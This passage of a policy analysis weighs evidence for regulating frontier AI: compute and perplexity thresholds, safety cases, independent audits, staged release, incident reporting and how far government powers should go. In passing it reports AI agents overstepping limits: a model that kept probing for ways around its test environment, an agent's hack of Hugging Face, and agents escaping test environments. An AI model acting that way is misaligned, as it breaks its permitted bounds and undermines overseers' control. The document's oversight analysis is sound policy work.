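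A fixed compute threshold also becomes less strict every year. Epoch AI estimates that developers need only about a sixth as much training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations when senators introduced S. 2938 in September 2025 would have taken about an eighth as many by the end of November 2026.

A regulator can still use compute to find large training runs early, as long as a smaller model can also come under the law by doing well on a cheap screening test. But a compute figure is not evidence of whether a particular model can help with a cyberattack.

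### Perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a measure closer to general ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed comparing developers' models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower numbers are better. Developers measure loss and perplexity after pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and before reinforcement learning.

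Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities emerge mainly as models get better at prediction. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them (quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for similar limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

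Dangerous-capability evaluations test only for threats that somebody has already imagined. The proposed perplexity limit addresses this weakness because it doesn't require a list of threats.

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Loss doesn't register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can move the number by changing how they train the model or format the test. And a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The evidence for the first objection is strong. The table sets loss against AECI, an index of general capability:

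| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

Comparing models from different companies is even harder. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If one model gives a word a 25% chance as a single token, and another splits it into two tokens with a 50% chance each, both give the whole word the same probability, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second has a perplexity of 2. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but companies also use their own code and text to measure loss, so Kaplan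 thinks outsiders can compare only the slopes of the companies' curves.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, makes some of the same criticisms but still considers perplexity highly useful. OpenAI's chart shows pretraining barely improving in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improving rapidly. A regulator watching that curve would have had good reason to order more tests in 2026, but would have missed most of the earlier progress. Kaplan prefers to use several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Combining them into one number would not solve the problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has a scale on which one extra point always means the same amount of improvement. A regulator can use perplexity, like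 compute, to decide when a model needs closer examination, but not to determine what the model can do.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on the long use of safety cases in safety-critical industries to rethink how AI developers should write them. A capability evaluation supports one premise of a safety case, and the developer has to supply the others.

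For example, a developer might argue that a model won't add much to the risk of serious cyberattacks because it lacks the necessary skill. The developer might also argue that attackers couldn't use the skill even if the model had it, because classifiers block their requests, monitors catch what the classifiers miss, and nobody can steal the weights. In an illustration with invented numbers, the first argument has a 90% chance of being right, and each of the three parts of the second has a 95% chance. The second argument needs all three parts, so it has about an 86% chance of being right if they are independent. If the two arguments are also independent of each other, the chance that at least one is right is about 98.6%.

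Now suppose new tests show that the model does have the skill. The developer's confidence drops from 98.6% to 86%, although the safeguards have not changed. Similarly, once OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the case for release depended on the safeguards. By contrast, when METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, it accepted the conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. A regulator who can see which premise the conclusion depends on also knows which new finding should reopen the decision.

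OpenAI adopted the approach in 2026. In September, its early guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards for each stage. OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them.

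A law that required a complete safety case now would therefore require something OpenAI is still learning to write, but it could reasonably require the argument in its current form, with the gaps marked. The bigger problem is that the safety case is written by a developer that wants to release the model. The developer chooses the premises and can leave out an inconvenient threat, so the document needs a reader with the time and access to challenge it.

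### Independent audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes that auditors verify companies' safety and security claims using confidential information, including training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. The auditors would examine the whole company because a sound evaluation of one model can still give a false picture of the overall risk. For example, no capability test would have found Anthropic's eleven-month gap in its classifiers, but an auditor checking whether the classifiers were running might have.

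Brundage and colleagues recommend the first of the proposal's four assurance levels as a baseline for frontier AI. This level matches the best current practice. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, which would give auditors more access and make them less reliant on what companies tell them. Auditors at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet. A legislature therefore can't count on an audit to catch a developer determined to mislead the auditors.

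An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding and withdraw it automatically when a condition no longer held. To stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, they propose standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. These protections matter for the FRONTIER Act because it would let each developer choose its own verifier.

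The Carnegie Endowment's November report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), examines how California should implement its transparency law, SB 53. It starts from the dilemma that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still needs to strengthen independent assessment and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. They see the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, a more modest aim than deciding whether each model is safe.

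Companies have begun to offer more access voluntarily. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it planned to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. This would be a large improvement on a week of sending prompts to a model, but a company can withdraw voluntary access if it dislikes the findings.

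Even with full access, an auditor can only confirm that a company ran a test properly. If nobody has shown that a virology quiz predicts real danger, an audited score measures only how well the model answered the quiz.

### Staged release and incident reports

Evidence from real use doesn't depend on a proxy task. In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group, watches what happens and then widens access. OpenAI says it uses what it learns from limited deployment to improve its evaluations and safeguards before expanding access. One model, for instance, kept looking for ways around the limits of its test environment when earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user.

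A trial period without serious incidents is limited evidence that a wider release would be safe. If 2,000 people use a model without a serious incident, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 0.15% of users. At that rate, a million users would produce 1,500 incidents. The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice every incident and that later users will resemble the first ones, but developers usually start with trusted partners, who are the least likely to attack anyone. Staged release does limit the damage while developers learn, unless they publish the weights, because they can't then return to an earlier stage.

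Incident reports cover what people and models actually did, so they can expose a threat that nobody thought to test for. In August, OpenAI gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* for strengthening its safeguards and slowing some development: its agent's hack of Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Each made the other more worrying, because the hack concerned how a model would use its capabilities, while the evaluation concerned how dangerous a model's capabilities could be.

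Incident reports arrive after the harm. They are useful for learning about frequent, limited failures, such as an agent escaping its test environment, but do almost nothing to rule out a rare catastrophe. An absence of reports may also mean that nobody noticed an incident or that the company didn't disclose it. Lehane says OpenAI supports a legal duty for companies to promptly notify any organisation whose security their model has bypassed during development or evaluation, if the model materially accessed, changed or destroyed the organisation's protected systems or confidential information. A regulator should probably ask for reports of near misses too, so that it can learn from them before a large disaster happens.

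### Positions on government power

People who agree about most of these weaknesses still disagree about what governments should do.

Some want binding release requirements now, such as the aviation-style regime that Anthropic proposed in June. The best argument for this is that some harms are irreversible and companies can't be relied on to hold back while their competitors advance. Giving regulators the power to block releases would also give developers a reason to produce the evidence regulators want, as it did with drugs. Supporters can concede that the tests are poor but argue that nobody will pay for good ones until release depends on them. But if passing the tests were enough for release, the government would be approving models on evidence that can't yet support approval.

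OpenAI's blueprint and S. 2938 would require testing without letting officials block a release because of the results. This suits the dilemma that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe, because officials could learn how reliable the tests are before making releases depend on them. But a developer could ignore a correct warning. By September, OpenAI seemed to want more, as Lehane called for governments to set shared safety bars that would determine when development should slow or stop.

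A third group would give the government power to block models under a statute that provides for hearings, deadlines and appeals, as the FRONTIER Act does for emergencies. The events of June make this attractive. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Dean Ball argued that the voluntary testing programme had become a licensing regime in practice and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. On this view, governments will restrict alarming models even without a law that provides for it, so the law should set rules for how they do it. But an official who must show an imminent catastrophe may not be able to act until it is too late.

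Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, opposes any requirement that AI models be approved before release. Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, much as Carpenter and Ezell do, that nobody can measure a language model's risks the way regulators measure a drug's. Lyons also argues that certifying a model as safe would give false assurance, and that the cost of certification would favour large companies over start-ups. Lyons would rely instead on companies' reputations and on lawsuits, and points out that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April without a government order.

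Much of this is right about certificates, but an official can act on a working attack against a hardened browser without foreseeing everything a model might do. Lawsuits come after the harm, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Lyons's example shows that one company was careful once, two months after it dropped its promise to pause.

Others doubt that control over individual models can do enough. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) estimates that other frontier models trail Anthropic's by a few months at most, and open-source models by less than a year, so a ban can at best delay the problem. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will do more to determine the pace of AI's effects. They urge institutional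 reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

Resilience means making the harm harder to cause and easier to survive, whichever model an attacker uses. Repairing software flaws faster would help against every model that can find them. AB 1864, a California bill that OpenAI endorsed in September, would require companies that make synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards, so an attacker with good written instructions might still be unable to buy the materials. These measures help even when a test misses a dangerous capability. But they take time, and some attacks may always be easier to carry out than to defend against. Delaying a model's release by a few months could help a lot if defenders used the time to fix the flaws it had found, but very little otherwise.

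### Restricting a model and clearing one

A law could let a bad test result restrict a model without letting a good result clear one for release, or it could do the reverse. Separating these two effects makes the positions on government power easier to compare.

A law could require models to pass an evaluation and still keep their existing safeguards, audits and reporting duties. If passing instead removed those requirements, the public could be worse off than with no testing, because dangerous models that passed would lose their safeguards.

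The second design also rewards repeated testing. A dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing the illustrative test. If its developer could commission five independent tests and submit only the best result, the chance of at least one pass would rise to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). A regulator could demand every result, but it would need to know about every test. Under the first design, the developer would prefer not to test at all, because a fail would block the launch and a pass would bring no benefit. A law that lets bad results restrict a model must therefore make testing compulsory and let officials choose some of the testers.

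Bad results need checking too. In the Fable 5 case, the public lost access to a model for nearly three weeks because of one disputed report. According to *AI #173*, the supposed bypass amounted to asking the model to fix some code. More than half of the models that fail one ordinary test are harmless, which is tolerable for a short hold but hard to defend for a long ban. The regulator could use the hold to get a second, independent test. A model that fails both tests has an 84% chance of being dangerous, while one that fails only one has about a 21% chance, still twice its chance before testing. A split result would justify stronger safeguards and a staged release, though perhaps not a continued ban.

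A demonstrated attack on a well-defended system can justify holding a release with much less supporting evidence, because the regulator has less to infer. The developer could still argue that its safeguards keep attackers from using the ability, as OpenAI did with Astra. The regulator would then be judging a safety case.

Results that suggest a model lacks dangerous capabilities can reasonably count a little toward clearing it for release. For example, a regulator might waive expensive laboratory studies for a model that does badly on basic knowledge tests after a serious attempt to elicit its capabilities. The hard case is an open-weight model close to the frontier. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't reverse a staged release or recall copies once incidents are reported. An audit can check the testing but can't replace it. The decision to publish such a model therefore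 depends almost entirely on a capability evaluation, even though this is the kind of evidence least able to justify clearing a model.
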